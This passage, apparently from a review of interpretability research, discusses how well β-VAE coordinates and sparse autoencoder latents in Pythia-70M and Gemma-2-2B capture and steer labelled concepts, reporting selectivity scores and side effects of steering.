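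Good alignment also didn't guarantee that people would agree on what a coordinate meant. The researchers showed 300 people traversals of the 11 coordinates that one β-VAE used and asked them to choose from 17 labels, including "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular label for a coordinate, compared with about 12% by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for one coordinate to 71% for another. The study recorded the neurons without changing their activity, so it shows that the coordinates predict the firing, but not that the macaques' brains use the neurons to recognise age or gender.

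### Thousands of latents in a language model

Researchers now ask the same questions about sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activity of large language models. Many find the latent that best matches a labelled concept, then try to control the concept by "steering", which means setting that latent to a high value while the language model runs.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested both steps on program-generated sentences, about 382,000 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject (news, science, fantasy or other). Each value is a yes/no label, which gives 11 in total. The researchers could also choose how strongly two labels correlated, such as science and positive sentiment. They studied two language models, Pythia-70M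 and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, with several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

Most latents responded to only one concept, as measured by the usual scores. DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high. The disentanglement score may be inflated, though, because a code with many more latents than concepts can score higher. Completeness was low, meaning several latents shared each concept.

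One latent was rarely enough to capture everything the autoencoder encoded about a concept. The researchers trained linear classifiers that could use only a limited number of latents, and gradually raised the limit. For most autoencoders, performance levelled off at about ten latents. With the oldest design, the ReLU autoencoder, it had not levelled off even at 50. The tests used simple concepts in artificial sentences, so the concepts that people care about in ordinary text may need more than ten latents.

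To steer the model, the researchers took the latent that correlated best with each label and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every label changed. Their selectivity score divides the change for the intended label by the sum of the changes for all the other concepts' labels, ignoring signs. A score of 1 means the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one.

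The next table gives the average selectivity when science and positive sentiment were only weakly correlated in training. The best result for any single label is in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalises total activity) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest values) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

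A selectivity of 0.45 means that the unintended changes add up to about 2.2 times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other labels, so each is typically a quarter to a third as large as the intended change. Steering raised the intended label. In Gemma, for example, steering towards science turned a story opening into one about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. But changing a latent usually changed other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues had expected it to change only its own concept, because the disentanglement scores were so high.

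One possible reason is that the latents that best detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that found almost no overlap between the two groups. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with latents chosen by their estimated influence on the final layer. Steering had much larger effects, but selectivity was slightly lower.

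Some of the side effects may also be due to the strength of the intervention, since five times the highest training value is far outside the normal range. Roy and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by fitting each sweep to the coordinate's own spread.

The side effects seem to occur because each latent has several effects of its own, not because latents interact. When the researchers steered two latents together, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). In principle, adjusting a second latent could offset a side effect, but controlling the concept would then take a combination of latents rather than one.
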